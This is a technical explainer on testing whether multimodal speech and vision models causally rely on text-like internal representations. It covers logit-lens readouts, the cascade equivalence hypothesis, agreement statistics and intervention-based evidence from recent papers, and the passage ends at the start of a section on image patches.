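# Testing whether multimodal models causally use text-like intermediate representations

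## What it means for a model to work through text internally

A multimodal language model takes in speech or images as well as written text. Developers usually build one by attaching an encoder for sound or pictures to a language model already trained on text, called the backbone. Although the finished system receives no transcript or caption, researchers who decode the vectors that the backbone computes from a recording or photograph often find words, and often the right ones. Decoding alone does not show whether the model uses those words as a step in producing every answer or whether they are a by-product of some other computation.

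Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, gave a speech model a synthesized recording of an unfinished sentence, "The capital of the United Kingdom is". The model had no training in transcription, yet its middle-layer states decode into the written words of the sentence and also into "London", which the recording does not contain.

Decoding alone can't establish that the model transcribes the speech, retrieves the fact as a text model would, and turns the result back into sound. The same words could be decoded if they merely formed alongside a retrieval process that bypassed them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the words. If the model uses them, removing "United Kingdom" from the states should make "London" disappear, and substituting "France" should make the model produce "Paris". Sternberg and colleagues did not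 try this, and they state that their methods show which information is accessible but not whether the model uses it.

### How sound and images enter a text model

A text model first splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. After that it processes only vectors, one per position. These vectors do not have to come from the lookup table, and most of the designs below rely on this.

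LLaVA, the vision-language model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), uses a pretrained image encoder called CLIP to turn a picture into a grid of feature vectors. A trainable matrix then projects each vector to the width of a word embedding. LLaVA 1.5 replaces the matrix with a small neural network. It works with 576 image patches, so 576 projected vectors enter the language model, followed by the embeddings of the written question. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* that these vectors don't resemble the embeddings of words for what the picture shows, such as "car" for a picture of a car. Decoding them against the vocabulary at the input gives no meaningful words, and recognisable words appear only in later layers.

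Speech models of the same family put an audio encoder where LLaVA has CLIP. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu et al., 2024) describes an encoder that is initialised from that of Whisper-large-v3, a speech recogniser, and produces one vector for roughly every 40 milliseconds of sound. Ten seconds of speech therefore fill about 250 positions in the backbone, Qwen-7B, while a transcript might need thirty or forty. Ultravox feeds audio into Llama-3.1-8B through a learned connector. *Voxtral* (2025) describes a Whisper-based encoder, an adapter that shortens the audio sequence by a factor of four, and a language decoder. Because Whisper was trained to transcribe speech, an encoder based on it may partly identify the words before the backbone processes the audio.

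*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) describes Qwen2-Audio differently, as a model whose audio enters by cross-attention, and uses this to explain why it behaves unlike Ultravox. In a cross-attention design, such as Flamingo, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* mentions as an alternative, the image or sound occupies no positions in the backbone's sequence. Instead, extra attention layers inside the backbone retrieve information from the image or sound. The report by Chu and colleagues never mentions cross-attention, but its brief description of the architecture fits either design. It describes an encoder, a language model, and an objective that predicts the next text token from the earlier text and the encoder's output.

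The code shows more clearly how audio enters the model. The open-source inference engine vLLM runs the published weights with its *qwen2 audio* module, which projects the encoder's output to the backbone's width, reserves one placeholder position per audio vector, and loads the backbone as an ordinary Qwen2 text model. An older release of the module includes the remaining step, a function that merges the audio vectors into the sequence of text embeddings. So Qwen2-Audio takes in sound the way LLaVA takes in image patches. Cross-attention therefore can't explain its differences from Ultravox, though they may well be real, and experiments on audio positions make sense in both models.

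The London example comes from another design. A separate module sorts short stretches of the waveform into a finite set of numbered units, which are tokens in the same vocabulary as the written words. The model takes in and predicts these units, and a decoder turns the predictions into sound. Its training data switch between writing and speech within a sentence, so a few written words are followed by units for the next few words, and then by writing again.

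This last difference affects how to interpret decoded hidden states. The London model's output vocabulary contains speech units as well as words, so a state that decodes into a word could have decoded into a unit instead. LLaVA and Qwen2-Audio can output only text, so decoding any of their states, or even pure noise, through the output vocabulary produces a text token. For these two models, the decoded text counts as evidence only if it is the right text.

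### Hidden states, and which of them can matter

The backbone is a stack of layers, around thirty in models of this size. Each layer updates the vector at every position by adding to it:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + f_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state, the model's vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $h_i^{0}$ is the input embedding or projected vector. The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ brings in information from other positions, and $f_i^{\ell}$ is the output of a feed-forward network that processes each position separately.

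After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the state at the final position $n$ and multiplies it by the output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores become probabilities for the next token:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(h_n^{L})\big)$$

Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. A mask enforces this by setting the attention score for every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero. So if a recording comes before the written question, the states at the audio positions don't depend on the question. A word decoded from those states may reflect the sound or a guess at how it continues, but not the question.

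At input positions before the final one, words decoded from the last-layer state $h_i^{L}$ play no part in producing the answer, though they may reflect something that mattered in an earlier layer. Attention in layer $\ell$ uses the states after layer $\ell-1$, so no layer uses the states after layer $L$. At these positions, $h_i^{L}$ is only multiplied by $W_{\text{out}}$ to predict the token after position $i$, and the generation procedure discards that prediction because the token is already in the prompt. The same holds for longer answers, because the new positions attend only to input states after layers 0 to $L-1$. Overwriting $h_i^{L}$ with noise at every input position except the final one would therefore leave the answer unchanged.

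(Layer numbers are treacherous here. A backbone with 32 layers has 33 sets of states if the count includes the input vectors, and "layer 31" is then the last but one. If the count starts from zero and leaves the input vectors out, layer 31 is the last, and its states at input positions are dead ends.)

### From the logit lens to the semantic hub

Reading hidden states as words goes back to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post "interpreting GPT: the logit lens". The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to a state from an earlier layer, as if the network stopped there. In 2024 Wendler and colleagues applied it to Llama-2. They found that when the model repeats or translates single words in languages other than English, its middle-layer states lie closer to English output tokens than to tokens of the language it is about to produce. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in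 *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found the same effect on ordinary Wikipedia text. They also found that it depends on the training data. In Baichuan-2, whose dominant language is Chinese, the intermediate states for English input lie closer to Chinese. They proposed that something similar holds for code, arithmetic, images and sound.

The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a region of the anterior temporal lobe integrates information from separate visual, auditory and other areas. For language models, the hypothesis is that inputs with similar meanings end up near one another in the middle layers whatever their form, that the model computes in this common space, and that the last layers convert the result into the required output. The rival view is that the backbone keeps a separate subspace for each kind of input. Wu and colleagues add that when one kind of data dominates training,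 usually English text, its tokens anchor the common space, so a logit lens can read it.

As a claim about modalities, this is still a loose conjecture. Many multimodal models have no output tokens for pixels or sound, so Wu and colleagues could test only whether matching inputs lie close together in those models. They also report that interventions in the shared space shift the output. But a speech model could have a semantic hub, a shared space of meanings, without ever representing the spoken words as words. In Wu and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the states for "5+3" resembled those for "two plus six" more than those for expressions with a different value, although a transcript of "5+3" would contain neither a two nor a six.

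### What "text-like" can mean

People call a hidden state text-like for at least three different reasons, and the arguments between them get muddled when nobody specifies which.

The state may align with the output vocabulary, so that applying the output matrix to it gives the word "capital" a high probability. The logit lens measures this relation between the state and the model's output matrix.

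Or the state may lie close to the states that real text produces in the same model. Here one runs the written sentence through the backbone as well and compares. Wu and colleagues make the comparison relative, because a raw similarity score between two vectors with thousands of dimensions is hard to interpret:

$$\text{sim}(h_{\text{speech}},\, h_{\text{transcript}}) > \text{sim}(h_{\text{speech}},\, h_{\text{unrelated text}})$$

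A model can represent two languages in a shared space without those representations being close to meaningful words in its output vocabulary. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations through several models, including BLOOM, a multilingual text model with a fairly balanced mix of training languages. In all of them, translations lay closer together than unrelated sentences did, most clearly in the middle layers. But in BLOOM's middle layers, the logit lens mostly returned symbols with no clear meaning.

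Results from speech call for similar caution. In one Llama-based model, Sternberg and colleagues recovered 71.7% of the words in natural recordings through the output matrix and 40.3% by closeness to text states. On synthesized prompts the order reversed, with 61.9% recovered through the output matrix and 68.1% by closeness to text states. The percentages are not comparable between methods because each method ranks a different list of candidate words, but the reversal is hard to explain if both measure the same property.

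In the remaining sense, a model works through text when it carries information from the image or recording at the positions of the written question. It can do this because attention lets those positions draw on everything before them. Neo and colleagues discuss preliminary evidence from Basu and colleagues (2024) that vision-language models first gather image information in text tokens. Suppose the question is "What colour is the car?", the car is red, and the state at "car" comes to hold that colour. In one sense the information has moved into text, but it may lie in a direction that neither decodes as "red" nor resembles what the written words "red car" would produce. Wiping the image positions in a late layer leaves the copy at "car" intact.

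### Readable, sufficient, necessary, used

Evidence on whether a model works through text comes in four grades. A text-like representation is readable if some readout (any method that turns hidden states into words or labels without altering the computation) recovers its content better than a fair baseline. It is sufficient if it alone can produce the behaviour. It is necessary if performance fails when it is removed without damaging anything else. It is used if it carries the information that decides the answer in an ordinary, undisturbed run.

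Suppose a speech model answers spoken questions about capitals, and a readout applied to the audio positions returns "the capital of the United" followed only by fragments. This text is readable but insufficient, because a text model given nothing else would have to choose between London, Washington and Abu Dhabi. If the speech model still correctly answers London every time, the missing information reached the answer in some other form.

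Suppose the readout returns the whole question, and a text model given that question answers "London". The words are then sufficient to produce the answer, but the speech model may not need them. If it has also learned a direct link from the sound of a country's name to its capital, and that link works by itself, the model will still answer "London" after every trace of the words is erased.

A representation can be necessary even if the model doesn't use its content to choose an answer. The model could be rewired again so that it answers only if the states at the audio positions contain the words of a question, and otherwise asks the speaker to repeat. Which capital it names depends entirely on the link from sound. Erasing the words would reduce accuracy to zero, just as it would if the words carried the answer. But if "the United Kingdom" were replaced with "France" in the word-like states,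 the model would still answer London.

The grades are not strictly nested. A model may rely on its internal words in every ordinary run and keep the link from sound as a fallback that takes over only when the usual route is blocked. Someone who erased the words in that model would see little loss of accuracy and correctly conclude that the model does not need them, even though it ordinarily uses them.

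Removal is also harder to carry out than to define. In a photograph of apples, Neo and colleagues found number words, possibly a count, at patches of background. They ablated those patches by replacing each input vector with an average one, and the model's description of the picture did not change. But the number words could still be decoded in later layers. The ablation had removed what those patches contributed without removing the number words, so the unchanged description doesn't show whether the model needs them. Neo and colleagues suspect that the numbers are an artifact of the backbone's processing. They may be right, but testing this would require an intervention on the later states.

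Billa sorts the evidence on speech models by whether it shows that text is present, sufficient or causally necessary. This scheme is more careful than most of the literature, but it has no separate category for the last version of the imaginary model. A model that gets the country from its internal words and a model whose internal words merely trigger a reply would both pass the test of necessity.

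## Choosing tasks and baselines before opening the model

A pipeline that transcribes a recording and passes only the transcript to a language model has to work through text. If a speech model does the same thing internally, its answers should resemble the pipeline's, including the wrong ones. Anyone can check this without access to hidden states. The check also helps in choosing tasks for later experiments, since erasing words from a model is uninformative if the model can't do the task.

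### The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis

Billa made this prediction precise under the name Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis ("cascade" is the usual word for such a pipeline). Let $A$ be the recording, $T$ the transcript that a speech recogniser produces from it, and $Y$ the correct answer. The acoustic surplus is

$$\Delta I_Y = I(A;Y) - I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ stands for mutual information, the average amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose people say "Great, another meeting" sincerely half the time and sarcastically the other half, and their tone always gives them away. The transcript is the same either way and carries no information about sarcasm, while the recording carries one full bit, so the surplus is one bit. For sorting spoken news reports into business and sport, the surplus is close to zero.

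Billa calls a task text-sufficient when the surplus is close to zero, and text-insufficient when the answer depends on something in the delivery that a transcript leaves out. On a text-sufficient task, the hypothesis predicts that a speech model and a pipeline with the same backbone will give the same answer to each item, right or wrong.

That prediction goes further than the formula, because mutual information only limits how well the best possible predictor could do. Billa argues that with no surplus, any model that recovers the transcript must produce the same predictions. But two language models can read the same perfect transcript and still disagree, so the hypothesis needs the clause about the backbone.

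For the text-sufficient tasks, Billa used a speech synthesiser to read out labelled text. This settles the question of surplus fairly well. A synthesised recording of a news item can't hold any information about its topic label that the written item lacks, because the synthesiser works only from the text. Any remaining surplus comes from the recogniser's mistakes.

### Measuring agreement

Two systems that both do well on a task will often agree, whatever they do internally. Billa corrects for chance with Cohen's kappa:

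$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the systems agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each picked labels at random with its usual frequencies. If each system uses each of four labels a quarter of the time, $p_e = 4 \times 0.25^2 = 0.25$. If the systems agree on 95% of items, kappa is then $0.70/0.75$, or 0.93.

This correction does not remove agreement that arises only because both systems are good at the task. If two systems are each right on 85% of items and their errors are independent, both are right on 72.25% of items and choose the same wrong label on another 0.75%. They therefore agree on 73% of items, which gives a kappa of 0.64.

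Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, avoided this when they compared image classifiers with people. They applied kappa to whether each answer was right, and took the chance level from the two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$p_e = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

For two systems with 95% accuracy, the overlap expected by chance is 0.905, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) points out, so raw overlap mostly reflects accuracy. For the two systems with 85% accuracy, it is 0.745. If they were right or wrong together on 95% of items, kappa would be 0.80. Billa leaves out the one task with open-ended answers, so the kappas below presumably compare the systems' answer labels. If so, the higher kappas are partly due to accuracy.

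*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive way to interpret kappa. When two systems use each answer equally often, kappa equals the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, drawing the rest at random, to produce the observed agreement. The paper also shows how kappa fails near perfect accuracy. If exactly one system makes no mistakes, kappa on right and wrong answers is zero however accurate the other is. Even with 400 items, the 95% confidence interval for a true kappa of 0.5 is about 0.2 wide.

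Shared mistakes are more informative than shared successes because a question has one right answer and often several wrong ones. Billa therefore also reports error overlap, the probability that two systems give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If each system picks randomly among the wrong labels, the chance level is $1/(C-1)$ for $C$ labels, or one third for four labels.

Models choose some wrong answers more often than others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 language models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both erred, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time on average, far more than the one third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. A Llama model with vision and a related text-only Llama did so 97% of the time on these text-only questions, so a shared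 backbone can be enough to produce nearly identical mistakes.

### Matching the backbone

A speech model built on Llama may answer differently from a pipeline that ends in Qwen because their language models differ. To control for this, Billa paired the recogniser Whisper-large-v3 with the language model underlying each of three speech models: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal and Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio. Two further pipelines, one with a large Whisper model and one with a small one, used Qwen2.5-7B. They served as reference points and as the comparison for Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose backbone is not public.

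On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions about everyday knowledge, Ultravox's agreement (kappa) was 0.65 with the stronger Qwen2.5 pipeline and 0.78 with the matching Llama pipeline. A comparison with only the Qwen2.5 pipeline would have made the extra disagreement look like a sign that Ultravox does something with speech that a pipeline doesn't.

It is doubtful that the pipeline matched to Qwen2-Audio uses the same backbone. Qwen2-Audio's technical report lists the older Qwen-7B as its backbone, and Billa reads the model's hidden states at layer 31, whereas Qwen2-7B has only 28 layers. On sentiment, Qwen2-Audio agreed less with the supposedly matching pipeline (0.54) than with the Qwen2.5 pipeline (0.62). Billa concludes that Qwen2-Audio "genuinely diverges" from a pipeline, but a pipeline with the wrong backbone could produce the same result.

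Even the right backbone may have changed during training on audio. In *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades*, Jung and Choi (2026) compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with a pipeline of Whisper-large-v3 followed by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both systems heard 1,500 synthesised Korean questions about passages given as text. On clean audio, the speech model matched the reference answer exactly on 76.1% of the questions and the pipeline on 72.3%. The pipeline's language model reached only 72.9% when given the original written questions. Better transcription therefore could not have closed the gap, so the two language models, or the ways they receive their input, must differ.

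The obvious remedy is to also give the speech model the written question, as *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) does. On BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, a pipeline beat direct speech input by 7.5 percentage points but scored 5.3 points below written input. On another benchmark, SpeechMMLU, the pipeline did worse than direct speech. The paper notes that replacing audio with a transcript both introduces recognition errors and changes the form of the input, and that the accuracies can't separate these effects.

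### How closely speech models follow their pipelines

Billa ran the four speech models and five pipelines on six tasks. TriviaQA (factual questions), AG News (four news topics), SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) and CommonsenseQA were meant to be text-sufficient. The text-insufficient tasks, MELD and MUStARD, used natural speech from television. The task in MELD is to label dialogue from *Friends* with one of seven emotions, and in MUStARD it is to judge whether a speaker is being sarcastic.

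Ultravox and its Llama pipeline compare as follows:

| Task | Labels | Kappa | Error overlap | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 4 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.75 | – | – |
| MELD | 7 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| MUStARD | 2 | 0.55 | – | – |

(With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so error overlap is always 1.)

The agreement on AG News is about as high as we can expect from two different systems. Even the two Qwen2.5 pipelines, which differ only in the size of Whisper, had kappas of 0.93 to 0.98 with each other on the text-sufficient tasks. This shows that better transcription barely changes the answers, but it doesn't confirm that those tasks need only text, as Billa claims. Both transcripts leave out tone of voice, and the two pipelines also scored almost the same (51.8% and 51.3%) on MELD, where tone should matter.

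In 81% of the AG News items that both systems got wrong, the transcript was correct. For example, both classified "iTunes selling Band Aid song" as business, although the official label is science and technology. Billa attributes these mistakes to the backbone's reasoning, which is surely right, so they are weak evidence about the form in which the content reached the backbone. Shared mishearings are better evidence. In one CommonsenseQA item, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue to Canada, and both systems answered New York instead of Toronto. But shared mishearings could also arise because a word is hard to make out, or because the encoder and the recogniser are related.

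Qwen2-Audio's kappas on the text-sufficient tasks ranged from 0.54 to 0.85. The lowest, on SST-2, is close to what independent errors would produce. Qwen2-Audio classified 82% of the reviews correctly. If the system it was compared with scored 88%, as the Qwen2.5 pipelines did, and their errors were independent, the two would agree on about 74% of items, for a kappa of 0.49.

Agreement fell on emotion and sarcasm, as the hypothesis predicts, but it would also fall if the systems were just worse at these tasks and so had more room to disagree. The speech models' accuracy gives little sign that they benefit from hearing the speaker. On MELD, Ultravox scored 39.8%, Qwen2-Audio 43.6% and Phi-4-Multimodal 30.2%, all below the pipelines. Gemini matched the stronger pipeline on MELD and clearly beat it on sarcasm, 68.1% to 60.0%. Qwen2-Audio had a kappa of just 0.05 on sarcasm, but its accuracy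 on that yes-or-no task was only 52.8%, and a system that is nearly guessing will show little agreement beyond chance with any other.

Noise separated the systems further. With a babble of voices as loud as the speaker, the stronger Qwen2.5 pipeline lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points across the text-sufficient tasks, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on SST-2 and CommonsenseQA. Gemini went from 2 points ahead of the pipeline on SST-2 to 5.6 points behind. Billa expects pipelines with most modern recognisers to have the same advantage. Jung and Choi found the opposite in Korean, where Qwen2.5-Omni led at every noise level and its lead grew from 3.8 points on clean audio to 9.9 in the worst noise. Neither result establishes how speech models in general compare with pipelines in noise, because the Korean comparison covers only one speech model and the two comparisons used different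 noise and models with different training lineages.

A speech model may still use words internally even if its answers diverge from the pipeline's in noise, so comparisons on clean speech are easier to interpret. In an example from *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), Whisper transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the pipeline predicted the wrong object and action. The speech model could often recover the intended command in such cases, though it also made the reverse kind of mistake, replacing "rap" with "rock". It might recover the command without words, or it might hold both "heat" and "feet" as candidates at the same position and use context to choose between them, whereas the pipeline has to work from a single transcript.

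### Tone of voice against the words

MELD is an imprecise test of whether a model uses tone, because the words in its dialogue often reveal the emotion. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions that separates words from tone. It has four conditions. In the first, actors say neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones. In the second, words and tone express the same emotion, and in the third they conflict, as in sarcasm. The fourth has no words, only sounds such as laughs and sighs. In the three conditions with words, models receive the transcript, the audio, or both.

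Chen and colleagues compare each accuracy with a baseline that accounts for how often the model gives each answer. If the model picks label $i$ with frequency $p_i$ and the label is correct with frequency $q_i$, shuffling its answers at random would give an accuracy of $\sum_i p_i q_i$. This baseline matters most for written neutral sentences, where the correct answer is always "neutral". Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 85.4% there, against a baseline of 84.1%, so the score reflects little more than how often it outputs "neutral".

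Given only audio of the neutral sentences, the same model identified the emotion 34.0% of the time, against a baseline of 10.9%. Adding the written transcript, which carries no new information about emotion, lowered its accuracy to 19.8% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 34.9% to 41.7%. On laughs and sighs, all five models that accept audio scored between 15.7% and 22.7%. These scores were above their baselines of roughly 9% to 13%, but below the 32.6% they would have got by always choosing the most common emotion.

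Chen and colleagues conclude that audio models largely transcribe rather than listen. The drop in Qwen2.5-Omni fits this conclusion, since the written words pulled its answers away from what was in the audio. But a transcript of "It's eleven o'clock" can't explain the gap between 34.0% and 10.9%. Some information about tone reaches the answer by another path, even if the words often override it. A model can rely on text-like states for the content of an utterance and on something else for its mood, so a result on one task shouldn't be generalized to the other.

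### Words that the model can guess

Transcribing a word correctly doesn't mean that the model needed to hear it. In "the capital of the United Kingdom", the sound of "Kingdom" is nearly redundant. Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, measured how much each word depends on its own stretch of sound. They replaced that stretch with silence, kept the rest of the recording, and compared the probability of the word before and after. For a word made of $K$ tokens $b_t$, the Acoustic Evidence Contribution is

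$$\text{AEC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t} \log\frac{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, x)}{p(b_t \mid b_{<t},\, \tilde{x})}$$

where $x$ is the original recording and $\tilde{x}$ the edited one. In both runs the model receives the correct preceding words $b_{<t}$, so an earlier slip can't distort the comparison. If silencing a one-token word lowers its probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the ratio is 1.5. Sailor and colleagues count a contribution as high only when the ratio exceeds 2.

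The tests covered four speech recognisers and two general speech models, Audio Flamingo Next and Voxtral Small, on three collections of recordings. Depending on the system, between 33% and 49% of correctly transcribed single words fell below the threshold. The measure also predicted what the models wrote when they transcribed the edited recordings freely. Among the fifth of targets with the lowest contributions, 76% to 83% still appeared in the transcripts after the silencing, depending on the collection, compared with about 1% among the fifth with the highest.

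Sailor and colleagues caution that a low contribution doesn't show that the model produced the word from linguistic context alone. The word may have left traces in neighbouring sounds, or the model may combine weak evidence from several places. Even so, if a readout finds "Kingdom" at the audio positions, the state may hold the model's prediction of how the phrase continues. Items whose answers depend on a word the model can't predict, such as one country's name out of many, make it easier to tell whether the readout reflects the audio or a prediction.

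### Pictures with and without names

A picture has no transcript, so text-sufficiency has no direct equivalent in vision. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) varied whether the thing in the picture has a name. If a vision-language model turns visual input into words, it should do better on nameable things than on equally visible things without names.

Shahgir and colleagues' main task is correspondence, in which the model sees a marked point in one image and must choose the matching point among four in another. In photographs, some points have everyday names, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others, such as the joint between two frame tubes, don't. The researchers asked the model for an immediate answer, then for an answer after written reasoning. They also compared the hidden states at the marked points directly and chose the most similar candidate, which shows how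 much usable visual information the backbone holds at its best layer.

On items with named points, Qwen3VL-8B answered 53.8% correctly when it responded immediately and 65.3% after written reasoning, close to the 68.6% obtained by comparing hidden states. On items with unnamed points, it answered 40.3% and 47.9% correctly, while comparing hidden states gave 61.6%. Unnamed points are somewhat harder to match even from the hidden states, which explains part of the drop in the model's accuracy but not why its answers fall much further below the hidden-state results.

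The contrast is sharper with drawn shapes, which allow better control over size and visibility. After written reasoning, Qwen3VL-2B matched familiar shapes such as stars and circles 97.3% of the time. On random squiggles it scored 29.0% when answering immediately and 27.3% after reasoning, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while comparing its internal states gave 74.2%. The larger Qwen3VL-8B dropped from 57.1% to 37.7% on squiggles when it reasoned in writing, apparently misled by its own vague descriptions. Faces of celebrities and invented people gave a similar but less regular pattern. For Qwen3VL-8B, the gap between states and answers was nearly the same for celebrities (7.6 points) and invented faces (8.4 points).

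Shahgir and colleagues also applied the logit lens. In Gemma3-12B, the hidden states over a star decoded to unrelated words until around layer 30, then to "triangle" and "pointed", and then to "star". Those over a squiggle decoded to "legs". The researchers measured how much the decoded words overlapped between objects in the same image and found less overlap for the nameable objects.

To test whether names cause the advantage, they taught two models names for ten squiggles, using pictures with no more than two shapes and no matching between images. The names were ordinary nouns ("brick"), human names ("John") or random strings. Accuracy on the matching task rose in every case:

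| Model | Before | Random strings | Human names | Ordinary nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3VL-2B | 29.0% | 62.8% | 70.2% | 86.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 30.5% | 65.1% | 41.0% | 50.5% |

After learning the names, Qwen3VL-2B reasoned that the reference was a brick and option D was a brick, so the answer was D. This is strong evidence that a name is enough to support the task. The names may not explain the whole gain, though, because learning them requires distinguishing the shapes, and the training also made the squiggles easier to tell apart by comparing hidden states. A control that trained the models to distinguish the shapes without naming them would show how much of the gain comes from better visual discrimination.

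Shahgir and colleagues then trained the same two models directly on matching, using 1,000 pairs of squiggle images. Qwen3VL-2B reached 98.7% on new squiggles of the same complexity and 99.0% on small mazes, which were absent from its training. Its accuracy fell to 62.8% on the largest mazes, still far above its original 24.0%. The model can't have learned names for shapes it had never seen, and its decoded words were less distinct than those of the model that had learned ordinary nouns. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that semantic labels are sufficient but not necessary.

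"Necessary" here refers to what a model could learn to do. The trained model compares shapes without needing to name them, but the original model may still have depended on names whenever it succeeded. Testing this would require removing "star" from the original model's states and checking whether it can still match stars.

### Same answers from different computations

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the limit of all such tests with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list for every input but use different steps. Similar errors are therefore necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two systems use a similar strategy.

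A speech model with a semantic hub but no internal words could likewise give the same answers as its pipeline, including the same mistakes, because the backbone would work from the same meaning. Kappa and error overlap could both approach 1 even though the model had no internal transcript.

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Qwen2-Audio agrees with its pipeline much less closely than Ultravox does, yet Billa reports that erasing text-related information reduces both models to almost zero accuracy. It is unclear exactly what the erasure removed, but the difference in agreement didn't predict its effect.

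So the choice of items matters more for the next steps than a high kappa does. For questions about capitals, a useful item is one the model answers correctly whether the question is spoken or written, but no longer answers correctly when the country's name is silenced in the audio. If the model still answers "London" after hearing only "What is the capital of", the item can't show whether the model uses the words "United Kingdom".

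## Reading hidden states with the model's own output vocabulary

With suitable items in hand, a researcher can look inside the model and check whether its hidden states contain the spoken words at all. The logit lens usually comes first because it needs no training and no extra data. It treats an intermediate state as though it were the last one:

$$p_i^{\ell} = \text{softmax}\big(W_{\text{out}}\,\text{Norm}(h_i^{\ell})\big)$$

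This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary, at each position $i$ and after each layer $\ell$. A recording that fills 50 positions of a 28-layer model yields 1,400 ranked lists of tokens, and the right word may rank high in some of them by luck. The main difficulty is deciding which lists to check and what counts as a match.

### What the formula assumes

Each layer adds to the state, so the final state is the intermediate one plus everything that later layers contribute:

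$$h_i^{L} = h_i^{\ell} + \sum_{m=\ell+1}^{L}\big(a_i^{m} + f_i^{m}\big)$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, point out that the logit lens treats the later layers' combined updates to the hidden state as zero. This does little harm if those layers only sharpen a guess that is already there. But they may add a large constant or use different directions for the same information, and then the lens returns nonsense even though the state contains the word. Failing to find a word is therefore weak evidence that it is absent, especially in early layers. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how language models choose between scripts, decodes only the last ten layers, where the fragments are legible.

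Papers also differ in whether they apply the model's final normalisation before reading a state. Billa does, as do Sternberg and colleagues, but *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) gives the formula without it. In Llama and Qwen models, this normalisation divides the state by its overall size and then multiplies each dimension by a learned weight. The division changes only how concentrated the probabilities are, but the weights can reorder the words, so two papers could report different top words for the same state.

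### Matching words to tokens

For speech, the first step is to match positions to words. Sternberg and colleagues used Whisper-large-v3 to time the words in each recording, which gave a median of six positions per word. They then looked for the written word among the $k$ most probable tokens, ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

Many tokens in the vocabulary are fragments of words, so a word may have no token of its own. Sternberg and colleagues check only for a word's first token, and therefore count a split word as found when its first fragment appears. Neo and colleagues, who decoded image patches, guessed the full words from fragments. On a patterned sweater they found "swe" and "diam", which they read as "sweater" and "diamond". Both readings are sensible, but a person who can see the picture will tend to complete fragments to match it. Writing down the acceptable tokens before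 decoding prevents this.

Strict matching can reject correct decodings, such as "sofa" for an image patch showing a couch. The Aya-23 study handles this by summing the probabilities of synonyms in 13 languages and applying a threshold of 0.1 to limit false matches.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues measured how far the logit lens favours some tokens regardless of the input. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average distribution it gave differed from the model's average output by 4 to 5 bits. The final outputs of two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. They also found that the statistics of hidden states drift from layer to layer, so an output matrix made for the last layer fits earlier ones poorly. Their correction, the tuned lens, learns a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$ for each layer:

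$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

Training keeps the model fixed and adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final distribution at the same position.

That training target makes sense for written text but is awkward for speech and images. In Sternberg and colleagues' models, the final distribution at a speech position mostly concerns the next speech unit, so a tuned lens trained on speech could learn to turn a state that holds "Kingdom" into the unit that follows, hiding the word. In LLaVA, training never scored the predictions at image positions, so the lens has no meaningful target to match there. One could train the lens on written text and apply it to speech. Belrose and colleagues found that a lens trained on LLaMA worked well on Vicuna, a chat model derived from it, but the step from writing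 to sound is much larger. The logit-lens results for images and speech below all use the plain version.

### What image patches decode to

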